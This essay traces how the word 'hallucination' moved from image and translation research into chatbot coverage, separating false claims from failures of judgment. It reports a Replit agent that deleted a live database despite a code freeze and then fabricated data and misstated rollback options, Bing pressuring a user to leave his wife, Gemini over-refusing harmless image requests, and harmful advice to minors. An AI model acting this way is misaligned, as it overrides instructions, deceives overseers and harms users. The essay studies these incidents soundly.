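# The word "hallucination" and AI failures of value and judgment

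## What the word meant in AI, and two kinds of failure

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is an output that reads fluently but is false or unsupported by the system's source material. The familiar examples come from chatbots such as ChatGPT. These run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Engineers used the word long before these chatbots existed, and not always as a criticism. More recently, people have also applied it to outputs that are offensive, reckless or cruel, which may contain nothing false. Two hypothetical answers show why people disagree about this broader use.

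A tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit because the paint has faded. The chatbot replies that the courts settled the point in *Pellworth v. Castle Row Lettings* (1994), gives a page number and quotes a sentence from the judge. Neither the case nor the quotation is real.

A woman tells a chatbot that her father has early dementia and calls her six times a day. The chatbot correctly explains that the disease damages memory for recent events, that he probably does not remember the earlier calls, and that people in his position often withdraw when their lapses embarrass them. It then advises her to tell him coldly, every time, how often he has already called, until he is too ashamed to pick up the phone. Nothing in this answer is false, and the advice might even stop the calls.

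The invented court case is an **epistemic failure**, a failure about what is true or supported. Epistemic failures include false claims, made-up sources and misplaced confidence. The advice about the father is a **normative failure**, a failure about what is right, fair or wise. More specifically, it is a **judgment failure**, a normative failure in choosing what to do or advise, which can occur even when every relevant fact is right. Some normative failures involve no advice, such as when a chatbot stereotypes people by making every surgeon in its stories a man and every nurse a woman.

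A law librarian can establish in a few minutes that *Pellworth* does not exist, but can't look up whether a daughter should shame her father. A reader could accept everything the chatbot said about dementia and still either accept or reject its advice. The two kinds of failure do overlap in practice. A reply that urges a diabetic to stop taking insulin and cites an imaginary trial is both false and dangerous. But until 2023 the technical literature used "hallucination" almost entirely for epistemic failures, except for some engineers who used it for something they did not consider a failure.

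### Invention as a method

In the mid-1980s Eric Mjolsness, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, wanted a neural network that would clean up images of fingerprints. Sweat pores leave holes in the ridges of a print, and false bridges join one ridge to the next, so a computer finds branches and endings that aren't there. In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (Mjolsness, 1986), he planned first to build a network that turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like stripes, and then to modify it to turn a real, noisy print into a similar clean one. The network had to be able to produce plausible fingerprints before he could make it produce the right one. He called the first stage, with random input, "hallucination."

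The better-known use came from Baker and Kanade, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. *Hallucinating Faces* (2000) described a way to enlarge faces that are only a few pixels across, as they often are in surveillance footage. Their program could turn a few slightly shifted shots of a face, each 12 by 16 pixels, into one image of 96 by 128. Each shot has 192 pixels and the enlargement has 12,288, so most of the detail had to come from somewhere other than the shots.

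It came from other people's faces. For each point in the picture, the program searched a library of sharp face photographs for the one that looked most similar at that point at coarse resolution, and copied that photograph's fine detail. It then looked for the large image that made this sum as small as possible:

−ln Pr(small image | large image) − ln Pr(large image)

The left-hand term grows when the large image, shrunk back down, fails to match what the camera recorded. The right-hand term grows when the large image departs from the detail borrowed from the library. The best result is therefore a compromise between the recorded image and what faces usually look like. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," Baker and Kanade wrote, describing something that worked. In a test on 100 people, once the program had about 5,000 training samples, it almost never did worse than a standard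 method of smoothing between pixels. It did worse than that method on 50 miscellaneous pictures, mostly of outdoor scenes, because what it had learned about faces didn't help with them.

Baker and Kanade acknowledged that enlargement adds no new information. They argued that it was still useful to people, because a witness who saw the enlarged face would be much more confident about whether they had met the person. Critics later objected to nearly the same effect in chatbots, whose extra detail raises a reader's confidence without adding any evidence.

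Researchers who worked on text used the word more negatively from the start. In *Automatic summarising of English texts*, a Cambridge dissertation submitted in December 1982, Tait discussed the weaknesses of FRUMP, an early program for analyzing text. FRUMP would find matches for its expectations in a text regardless of what the text contained, and Tait called this "the hallucination of matches". Pearson (2024) quotes the phrase in *Why “Hallucination”?*, a history of the term for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. Tait objected both to FRUMP's mistakes and to the lack of any sign that it had had difficulty, and thought it would probably be better for such a system to produce no analysis at all.

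### Fluent and unrelated

The error sense became common when neural systems began to replace statistical ones in machine translation in the mid-2010s. Statistical systems assembled translations from phrases, while neural systems generate a whole sentence word by word. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared the two by training German–English systems of both types on five separate bodies of text (law, medicine, computing, the Koran and subtitles) and testing each system on the kinds of text it had not seen.

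One test sentence was the subtitle *Schaue um dich herum*, "Look around you." The neural system trained on computing texts translated it as "Switches to paused," and the one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls." An older type of system trained on medical texts produced "Schaue by dich around." Anyone can see that this last translation is bad, but a reader who knows no German can't tell that the sentence about souls is wrong. Koehn and Knowles warned that such "hallucinated content" would mislead people who use machine translation to get the gist of a foreign document.

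Scarce training data could trigger the same kind of failure as unfamiliar subject matter. Koehn and Knowles trained a neural English–Spanish system on about a thousandth of the available data, and it translated a headline-like sentence about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into a Spanish phrase about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination.

A year later the word was a technical term. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". They found a way to provoke such translations in many common variants of the neural design, and made them significantly rarer by adding altered examples to the training data. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, described hallucinations as "fluent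 but unrelated to the source". They found that on unfamiliar kinds of text, neural systems produced fluent translations that lost the meaning of the source, whereas statistical systems mostly kept the meaning but were not fluent. Several remedies raised the neural systems' overall scores but did little to restore the meaning.

None of these definitions mentions truth. "Take heed of your own souls" is a command, so it can't be false, but it doesn't match the meaning of the German.

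Computer vision researchers raised the same complaint at about the same time. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, studied programs that caption photographs and found them prone to mention objects that were not in the scene. The models that hallucinated more tended to make errors that came from language priors, meaning expectations about which words usually go together, and not from misreading the picture. In Baker and Kanade's terms, the models' expectations had outweighed the evidence. The models with the best scores on standard measures of caption quality did not always hallucinate less.

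Pearson concludes that "hallucination" has two separate histories in AI. The usual account has only one, in which the word described a welcome technique in 2000 and came to mean an unwelcome fault in the later 2010s. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of this account, dating the word's first appearance to Baker and Kanade's work in computer vision, and *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) gives a similar one. The account is roughly right for images, provided that it starts with Mjolsness, and the meaning had clearly changed by 2018. It is wrong for text, because Tait was already using the word for a fault in 1982. Pearson adds that specialists in reconstructing faces still use the word approvingly. The text researchers' meaning became the best known because the best-known AI products write text.

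### The 2022 definition

Researchers applied the word to summarization after translation. An abstractive summarizer writes new sentences instead of copying them from the article, so it can add claims the article doesn't support. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries they examined. They also sorted the errors into two types, which Ji and colleagues adopted in a survey that became a standard reference.

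Ji and colleagues define hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They defend borrowing the term from psychology by pointing to a resemblance. A person who hallucinates has an unreal perception that feels real, and hallucinated text reads as though it were based on something, although it is hard to find out what.

An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source. In the survey's example, an article says that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary gives the year as 2021. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In the example of this kind, the article says that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year although clinical trials have begun, and the summary says that China has started trials. The article does not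 mention China, so a reader with only the article cannot tell whether the claim is true.

That possibility is the reason to distinguish faithfulness from factuality, which ordinary speech often treats as the same thing. **Faithfulness** is agreement with the source text the model received, and **factuality** is agreement with the world. If a newspaper misprints the date of the Ebola approval as 2018, a summary that repeats the error is faithful but false. One that gives the correct year, 2019, is a hallucination by the 2022 definition because it departs from the source, even though it is true. Some researchers measure factuality against the source too, which removes the distinction, but Ji and colleagues follow Maynez and colleagues in keeping it.

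In the summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, most hallucinations were extrinsic, meaning that they added information the source didn't support. Over 90% of these additions were erroneous, so lack of support was a fair predictor of error. Models that had learned from large amounts of general text before they learned to summarize had the highest share of extrinsic hallucinations that were factual, presumably because they had more background knowledge to draw on. As models come to contain more correct information, an unfaithful statement is less likely to be false, and lack of support predicts error less well.

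The definition also covers some cases that few people would expect. Language models can reproduce a real person's email address or telephone number from their training data. Ji and colleagues count this as a form of hallucination because the information does not appear in the input, even though it may be accurate. The output is harmful because it invades the person's privacy.

### Chatbots and dictionaries

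People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't supply an article for the answer to be faithful to. Ji and colleagues had already noticed this problem in research on question answering, which had no settled definition of hallucination and mostly treated knowledge of the world as the source. When the source is knowledge of the world, "unfaithful" comes to mean "false", and the technical term is close to an everyday one.

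There were early signs of the shift. In a 2015 blog post, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote about models that hallucinated plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. In 2021 Meta warned that its BlenderBot 2 chatbot was prone to hallucinations, by which it meant confident statements that are not true. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and by January 10, 2023, *The New York Times* was explaining the term to readers with the example of a chatbot that might claim Mark Twain's jumping frog could talk. That spring a lawyer in New York filed a brief with six precedents that ChatGPT had made up, much like *Pellworth*, and the judge fined him and a colleague $5,000.

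Scholars outside computer science took up the word just as fast. Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases for work published between 2013 and October 2023 and collected 333 papers that defined AI hallucination, though the definitions were not always compatible. They found hardly any definitions from outside computer science that predated ChatGPT.

In the spring of 2023 Grammarphobia, a blog about the English language, reported that no standard dictionary yet recorded the chatbot sense. Later that year Cambridge Dictionary added one and made "hallucinate" its word of the year. By its definition, an artificial intelligence hallucinates when it produces false information. Dictionary.com reported a 46% rise in searches for the word. The Cambridge definition is broader than that of Ji and colleagues because it requires no source text, but also narrower because it excludes true but unsupported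 additions to a summary. Neither definition concerns fairness, kindness or good sense.

Grammarphobia points out that when "hallucinate" entered English in the 1500s, it meant to blunder or be mistaken. The earliest known use of "hallucination" for seeing what is not there is in a 1646 book by the physician Sir Thomas Browne. A chatbot that invents a court case hallucinates in the original sense, which doesn't require a mind that perceives things. But most modern readers will think first of the perceptual sense, which is the one critics of the metaphor object to.

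### Retrieval, alignment training, refusal and sycophancy

Arguments about whether false answers and harmful ones belong together depend on how developers try to prevent each, and four terms come up constantly.

*Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, means giving a model documents to answer from. A search program finds passages that seem relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then has a source again, so a checker can measure faithfulness directly by comparing the answer with the passages. Factuality still depends on the passages, because a model can faithfully repeat a web page that is wrong.

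*Alignment training* teaches a model to follow instructions and keep within limits its developers have chosen, which can concern truth, conduct or both. It comes after the model has learned to predict text. Without it, the model will continue a conversation in whatever way is likely, which can be insulting or dangerous. Developers typically train the model on examples of good answers and on ratings of which answer is better.

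*Refusal* is a model's trained behavior of declining harmful requests, such as a request for help stalking someone. It serves a different purpose from admitting ignorance, though the two are easy to confuse because both leave the user without what they asked for. A chatbot that tells the tenant it knows of no relevant case is avoiding a falsehood. When it refuses to help a stalker, it is protecting the victim, and it may have all the information it needs to answer.

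*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or good advice. It can cause either kind of failure. If a user insists that regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021, a sycophantic chatbot drops the correct date and agrees. If the woman with the ailing father says that a little shame would do him good, the chatbot may praise her for being firm, even if everything it says about dementia is true.

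## How companies and reporters applied the word to harmful and offensive behavior

The word "hallucination" has appeared in company statements and news stories about an AI that tried to break up a marriage and one that deleted a customer's database. Cambridge Dictionary's 2023 definition covers only an AI that produces false information. Companies rarely called the bad behavior a hallucination outright. More often, they used the word near an apology or a warning, and reporters connected it to the behavior.

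### Bing's declaration of love

Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, describes a two-hour conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine on the evening of Valentine's Day. Roose, a technology columnist for *The New York Times*, was deliberately testing its limits. He brought up Carl Jung's "shadow self", the part of the psyche that people hide, and asked the chatbot to describe its own with as little filtering as possible. It listed wishes that included hacking computers and spreading propaganda. After about an hour, it said its name was really Sydney and that it loved him. When he said he was happily married, it insisted that he and his wife didn't love each other and had just had a boring Valentine's dinner, and it tried to persuade him to leave her.

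Part of this was an epistemic failure, because the chatbot had no information about the dinner, which Roose says was lovely. But pressing a man for much of an hour to leave his wife was a normative failure, and would have been even if the dinner had been dull and the marriage unhappy.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had declared its love, but that teasing an AI model down a "hallucinatory path" takes it further and further from "grounded reality". He said that Microsoft might experiment with shorter conversations. Scott was treating the whole episode as a drift away from the facts. That explanation fits badly with Roose's column, which shows that the chatbot could still do ordinary work after more than an hour of supposed drift. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice with links before it went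 back to the subject of love.

Roose himself used the word in two ways. Early in the column he gives the engineers' meaning, "making up facts that have no tether to reality". He then says that he no longer considers factual errors the biggest problem with these models, and worries more that they will learn to push people into destructive acts. Near the end he writes that the models "hallucinate, and make up emotions where none really exist." An invented emotion is still a kind of false claim, if "I'm in love with you" is a report about the machine. Roose never applies the word to the pressure on his marriage, which is not a claim.

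Six months later AuntMinnie, a news site for radiologists, reported that people had attributed the chatbot sense of the word to this column. The sense is older than the column, but anyone who learned the word from Roose learned it from a story mostly about a chatbot's conduct.

Other coverage of Bing did not use the word "hallucination". The headline of WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* quotes a technology reporter named O'Brien, whom the chatbot had compared to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. "Unhinged", like "hallucination", is borrowed from the language of mental illness, but readers would not take it to mean that the chatbot got its facts wrong.

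### Snap's warning and its readers

Eleven days after Roose's column, Snap released a chatbot called My AI for paying Snapchat subscribers. Its announcement, *Say Hi to My AI* (2023), warned that the product, like all such chatbots, was "prone to hallucination and can be tricked into saying just about anything". These are two separate faults, because a chatbot can hallucinate when a user asks an innocent question, but tricking it takes a user who wants to. A few lines later, Snap told users not to rely on the chatbot for advice and wrote that it had designed My AI to avoid "biased, incorrect, harmful, or misleading information", but the announcement never calls bias or harm a hallucination.

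Reporters read the warning less closely. SiliconANGLE's *Snapchat unveils AI chatbot powered by OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2023) took it as an admission that such chatbots "can behave strangely", as Microsoft had just found out. Fortune (2023) mentioned criticism of chatbots for "offensive, inaccurate, or biased answers", then wrote that Snap had acknowledged the issues and quoted the line about hallucination as the acknowledgment. *Snap Says “Sorry In Advance” For New AI Cock-Ups*, in the Australian trade magazine B&T, quoted the warning and joked, "So, if it goes all racist, don't blame Snap."

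According to Fast Company Middle East, when testers posed as children, Snap's chatbot My AI told a supposed 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol and cannabis and advised a supposed 13-year-old about a first sexual experience with a 31-year-old. The magazine added that Snap had warned users of "wildly inappropriate" responses, and as evidence it quoted the company's sentence about hallucination and trickery.

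That sentence describes what happened poorly. Nobody had done more to trick the chatbot than state an age, and a tip for masking the smell of alcohol can be accurate, which makes it more harmful to the child. My AI noted that the activities might be illegal, so it had a relevant fact right and gave the advice anyway. This was the same kind of judgment failure as the advice to shame a father with dementia.

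By August 2023, B&T was using the word even more loosely. After My AI had an outage, users posted its odd replies, one of which was just the word "red". B&T's *Snap’s My AI Chatbot Goes Rogue & Users FREAK OUT* explained that chatbots often say "strange stuff — often termed 'hallucinations.'" A reply of "red" makes no false claim and insults nobody. It might count as a hallucination under Ji and colleagues' 2022 definition, which includes nonsensical text, but B&T's definition would also cover a strange threat or declaration of love.

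### Google's images and Google's "non-sensical" message

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, admitted in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that some of the images were "inaccurate or even offensive" and gave two causes. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, so that a user who asked for football players or someone walking a dog would not get only one ethnicity, but it had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

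A historical scene with the wrong people in it is an epistemic failure, similar to the photograph captions that Rohrbach and colleagues studied. In both cases a learned expectation overrode the evidence, but Google had introduced its expectation deliberately, for the sake of fairness. Refusing to draw one group of people while drawing others is a normative failure, and the refusal produces no picture that could be false.

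Raghavan mentioned hallucination only after explaining all this, in a general caution about the product. "Hallucinations are a known challenge with all LLMs" (large language models), he wrote, adding that sometimes "the AI just gets things wrong". "Wrong" here could mean false or bad, since the post was about images that were both. The remark also fits poorly with the rest of the post, because a challenge common to all LLMs can't explain a fault that Google had just traced to its own tuning.

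The trade press repeated the word. Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* reported the tuning problem accurately, but summarized Google's caution as saying that the AI was "prone to hallucinations" and might still make inaccurate images. CXOToday's *Google Pauses Images on Gemini* described the episode as the latest gaffe in a debate about "hallucinations, inaccuracies and generic content" running since ChatGPT's launch. That list omits fairness, although a decision about fairness had caused the problem.

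Nine months later Gemini told a student to "please die". Google's statement, which CBS News quoted in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, did not use the word "hallucination". The company said that large language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this was an example, and that the message had violated its policies. The student's sister called the message malicious, and the siblings told CBS News that it was more serious than nonsense. They had a point, because although "nonsensical" is half of the definition of hallucination in Ji and colleagues' survey, the message was easy to understand. It was a normative failure, and only Google's description of it as a policy violation fits.

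*Google's generative AI Gemini is suspected of going out of control* (2024), published by the small Taiwanese technology site KOCPC, began by noting that AI can "experience hallucinations or talk nonsense". It recalled that another Google product had suggested putting glue in pizza sauce and claimed that dogs had played in the NBA, then called Gemini's abusive message to a student "even more shocking". In effect, the article placed abuse at the far end of a scale that begins with silly mistakes.

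### The deleted database

Coverage of a programming tool in July 2025 applied the word in more ways than coverage of any of these cases. Replit, a Californian company, sells an AI agent that writes software and carries out changes to it. Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, spent 12 days building an application with it by describing what he wanted in ordinary language. Although he had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, the agent deleted his live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Lemkin said that it had then fabricated reports and user data. Its messages to him also stated incorrectly that he could not restore the database by rolling back to an earlier state.

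The deletion was a failure of judgment, because the agent had the relevant information: Lemkin had given it the instruction repeatedly. The agent wrote afterwards, "You told me to always ask permission. And I ignored all of it." It also called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment", of which "failure of judgment" is accurate, and explained that it had "panicked". That explanation is not evidence of panic, because a language model can write a plausible confession without any access to what caused its earlier action.

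The agent's claim about the rollback was an epistemic failure, a false statement about what was technically possible, and Replit used the word narrowly here. SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, reported that the company had restored the data from a backup and attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination". Fortune (2025) reported instead that Lemkin had recovered the data manually and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

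The web address of SFist's article combines the separate events in the phrase "hallucinates a cover up". This is close to a contradiction, because people who cover something up know what they did and want to hide it, while a hallucination in the narrow sense involves no plan to hide anything. Other outlets treated the behavior as deliberate. Gil's article for the technology site Gizmodo, *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, repeated Lemkin's words "rogue" and "deceptive". The security news site The Cyber Express put the accusation in its headline, *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025).

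The same article in The Cyber Express also used the forgiving word "hallucination", and stretched it. It defined hallucinations as cases where "AI outputs unpredictable or inaccurate results", which is broad enough to include the deletion. In the article, a Replit spokesperson called hallucination an ongoing battle and mentioned better prompts and "grounding" models, which means giving them reliable context to work from. Good documentation about backups might well have prevented the false claim about the rollback, but it seems less likely to have saved the database, since the agent already had instructions not to touch anything. The spokesperson's "key mitigation" was a barrier between the agent's workspace and the customer's live data, which blocks a deletion whatever the agent outputs.

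Kriti Goyal, a machine-learning engineer whom The Cyber Express interviewed, avoided the single label. Goyal thought that the agent had failed technically, but also that it had failed to follow instructions and to be truthful, and that ordinary software tests aren't built to catch the last two kinds of failure.

### Grok's extremist posts

Elon Musk's company xAI could easily have described some posts by its chatbot, Grok, as hallucinations. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recalls that in May 2025 Grok engaged in Holocaust denial and repeatedly raised false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. These statements were false as well as hateful, so even the dictionary's definition of hallucination would have covered them. xAI instead blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's standing instructions.

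Another incident followed in July. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that xAI updated Grok's instructions over the July 4 holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. The Grok team apologized and blamed "deprecated code" that had left the chatbot susceptible to extremist posts by users of the social network X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", according to CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted*. This describes over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when doing so sacrifices truth, safety or integrity.

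None of these explanations calls the posts hallucinations. One reason may be that xAI wanted to point to a specific fault it could say it had fixed, whereas Snap and Google had been warning about a weakness of every chatbot. The Forward, a Jewish news organization, did write of "conspiratorial hallucinations", just after discussing what might follow if an AI said that Jews were conspiring to rule the world. The phrase expresses moral disgust, but it still refers to a false claim.

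The choice of words is harder when a factual mistake lies behind a harmful act. Suppose an agent is told it is working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration has connected it to the internet, and it breaks into a real company's computers. Its developer could describe this as a factual mistake, because the agent treated real computers as simulated. If the agent had plenty of evidence that the computers were real and continued anyway, "reckless" would be a better description.

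If the same agent created fake accounts to pressure someone who stood in its way, the accounts would be fabrications, like the made-up data in Lemkin's application, but they would plainly serve the agent's task. "Hallucination" is easier to defend as a description of the false claim about Replit's rollback, because that claim served no known purpose.

| Incident | The company's wording | A wider use in the press | Kind of failure |
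|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | "hallucinatory path" | Roose: models "make up emotions" | Both |
| My AI, 2023 | "prone to hallucination", as a general warning | Fast Company Middle East: the warning covered bad advice to minors | Normative |
| Gemini images, February 2024 | "a known challenge with all LLMs" | CXOToday: one more gaffe in the hallucination debate | Both |
| Gemini message, November 2024 | "non-sensical responses" | KOCPC: a more shocking case after hallucinations | Normative |
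| Replit, July 2025 | "hallucination", for the rollback claim | SFist: "hallucinates a cover up" | Both |
| Grok, May and July 2025 | "unauthorized modification"; "horrific behavior" | The Forward: "conspiratorial hallucinations" | Both |

### How common the wider use is

Measuring how often reporters use "hallucination" this way requires a sample that wasn't chosen because the word might appear in it. Two studies of news coverage come close to providing one.

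Yadlin and Marciano (2024), in *Hallucinating a political future*, collected 16,600 English-language items about ChatGPT from its first year and closely read 294 from the three days with the most coverage. They treat hallucination as a type of misinformation, and every journalistic use they quote concerns facts. NPR, for instance, told its audience that hallucinating meant "confidently stating things that are just straight-up made up". Biased and harmful answers appear elsewhere in their findings, described in other terms.

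This is some evidence that the narrow sense was the normal one in 2023, but the choice of days limits it. Coverage on those days centered on Google's unveiling of its Bard chatbot, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's testimony to the US Congress. None of these stories was about a chatbot behaving badly, and the Bard announcement came a week before Roose's evening with Bing. Yadlin and Marciano were also looking for storylines and did not count how often each sense occurred.

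The two media scholars use the word more broadly than the reporters they quote. Their discussion of hallucinations includes a prediction that campaigns could use chatbots to target undecided voters, and Altman's worry about the ability of models "to manipulate, to persuade". This extends the word to persuasion, even though a chatbot can persuade a voter with true statements.

A larger and later study, *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026), relied largely on computer analysis. It covered 18,032 articles published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. A program placed words close together when they occurred in similar contexts. It placed "ChatGPT" near words about education, and "Bard" and "Gemini", the successive names of Google's chatbot, near words about user interaction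 and near "hallucination". This method can't show whether the pattern came from stories about Google's factual errors, from the image controversy, or from Google's own statements about that controversy.

Nguyen and Wischnewski also found that only 8.8% of the articles focused on language models explicitly described them as agents with minds. They argue that human-like language in the news sometimes repeats a company's story, sometimes serves as conventional shorthand, and sometimes is an attack. The Replit coverage included at least two of these uses, the company's explanation ("hallucination") and the customer's accusation ("lied").

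In September 2025, the software developer Willison wrote that "hallucination" is "frequently mis-applied", though this was an impression and he gave no count. He was commenting on a piece about Google's AI search mode, which usually handled a common piece of misinformation correctly but occasionally presented it as true. That failure is purely factual, not offensive or reckless, but even so it was not a hallucination by the 2022 definition if the system was faithfully repeating a web page.

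## The case for keeping the word to false or unsupported claims

Willison's complaint that people misapply "hallucination" assumes that the word has a correct use. The best argument for a narrow meaning is that it makes hallucinations easier to measure. An engineer who says that a change cut hallucinations by a third must have counted them before and after, using a test that gives the same result when two people run it. That test needs a standard of correctness, such as an answer key or a source document. People can usually check whether a claim is false against such a standard, for example by looking up *Pellworth* in the law reports, but they have no comparable standard for whether a daughter should shame her father.

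Under the instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), an answer is a hallucination if it contradicts the reference answer, contradicts itself, or gets a specific checkable detail wrong, such as a name or a date. A statement that merely goes beyond the reference answer does not count. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) recommends reserving "hallucination" for abnormalities and artifacts that look realistic but prove false when compared with reference scans. Some imaging researchers had extended the word to dream-like pictures, which are much less likely to fool a doctor.

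Both definitions are narrower than the one in Ji and colleagues' survey, which also covers additions that may be true but the source doesn't support. So people who limit the word to faults in claims still disagree about which claims it covers.

### Asking the same question again

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter definition of hallucination and a test for it. They call an answer a hallucination only if it is wrong and expresses no doubt. They argue that nearly everything a current model writes is fluent, so fluency no longer distinguishes one kind of error from another. A wrong answer stated without a hedge is more dangerous than a hesitant one because nothing prompts the reader to check it.

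When a model gets a question wrong, Kim and colleagues ask it again, rewording the question without adding hints, varying the instructions, and changing the settings that control how random the model's word choices are. If any of these versions produces the right answer, they call the error a **semantic illusion**. The name comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a **confabulation**, a word that doctors use for the false accounts some patients give after brain damage. If no version produces the right answer but the model expresses doubt in at least one, they classify the case as **expressed uncertainty**, which they do not count as hallucination.

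These labels are meant to predict what will fix an error. If rewording the prompt produces the right answer, the model evidently has the information, and a simple change to the prompt or settings might be enough. Fixing a confabulation probably requires outside information or more training.

Kim and colleagues tried this on factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with two fairly small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. They used AI tools to generate 30 rewordings of each question, checked the results, and found that about ten were enough for stable labels. At first, the instructions didn't invite the models to admit ignorance. Of the questions the models got wrong, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the researchers told the models to say "I don't know" if they were unsure, confabulations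 fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%.

As that shift shows, the scheme awkwardly applies its label to a question across the whole set of tests rather than to the answer a particular user received. Suppose a chatbot confidently gives a user a wrong date and would have admitted doubt only under a different instruction. The scheme would classify this as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination, even though the user saw a confident falsehood.

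The line between illusion and confabulation also depends on how many rewordings the researchers try. One more rewording can turn a confabulation into an illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat their confabulation rate as an upper limit. For the typical semantic illusion, the right answer appeared in only 13% of rewordings with Llama and 17% with Gemma, and some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses.

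### Which errors the methods fixed

Kim and colleagues then used the labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven look for signs of uncertainty, for example by checking whether a model's answers agree with one another or by reading its internal activity. These seven corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they caught, but between 2% and 4% of the confabulations they caught. Methods that supply outside knowledge did better, correcting about 20% of confabulations, but they too had more success with illusions.

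Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because a method that works by changing the wording or settings is unlikely to correct an error that no such change can correct. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question and that the gap also appears for methods that do no rewording. The results for outside knowledge are the better evidence, because the definition of a confabulation allows for a search engine to supply the missing fact.

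The seven uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest average scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, the only class in which the model had already warned the reader. When the models were allowed to say "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations, though individual methods varied widely. A detector could therefore perform well overall mostly by flagging answers that already carried a warning.

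This result is the most useful one for supporters of a narrow meaning. Even among wrong answers to trivia questions, one label covers errors that need different fixes, and a single rate doesn't show which of them a method has fixed. Counting insults and bad advice in the same rate would make it even less informative. The evidence comes from short questions with known answers and from models much weaker than the best of 2026, so the percentages may not hold for other tasks or newer models.

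### Where Sherlock Holmes lives

A test also has to specify what counts as correct, which is harder than it looks even for facts. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) give a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London, and ask where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher working on general question answering might not, because it is true.

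Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls an output a hallucination should first state three things. The first is the *reference world model*, which is whatever the checker treats as the truth, such as a document, a database or the current state of a web page. The second is how much of that world the model had access to. The third is a *conflict policy*, a rule for what happens when sources disagree, such as "the passage overrides general knowledge". The checker then breaks the output into separate claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. If at least one claim is false, the output is a hallucination relative to that world and that rule. The two researchers in the Holmes case use different rules, so stating them would resolve their disagreement.

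The definition is meant to cover all earlier ones, and it nearly does, but it leaves out unsupported additions that may be true. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model gives a population for Freedonia, the imaginary country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. They mark that claim unknown, so it would not make the answer a hallucination unless the checker had a policy of treating anything missing from the source as false.

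Liu and colleagues separate hallucination from mistakes that a system can make even with an accurate picture of the world. In their example, an agent must click "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent reports that it is clicking "Submit", it is hallucinating, because that button does not exist. An agent that reads the page correctly makes a *planning error* if it then chooses a bad course of action, and an *instruction-following error* if it disregards its goal. Liu and colleagues say they want to stop "hallucination" from becoming shorthand for any failure by an agent.

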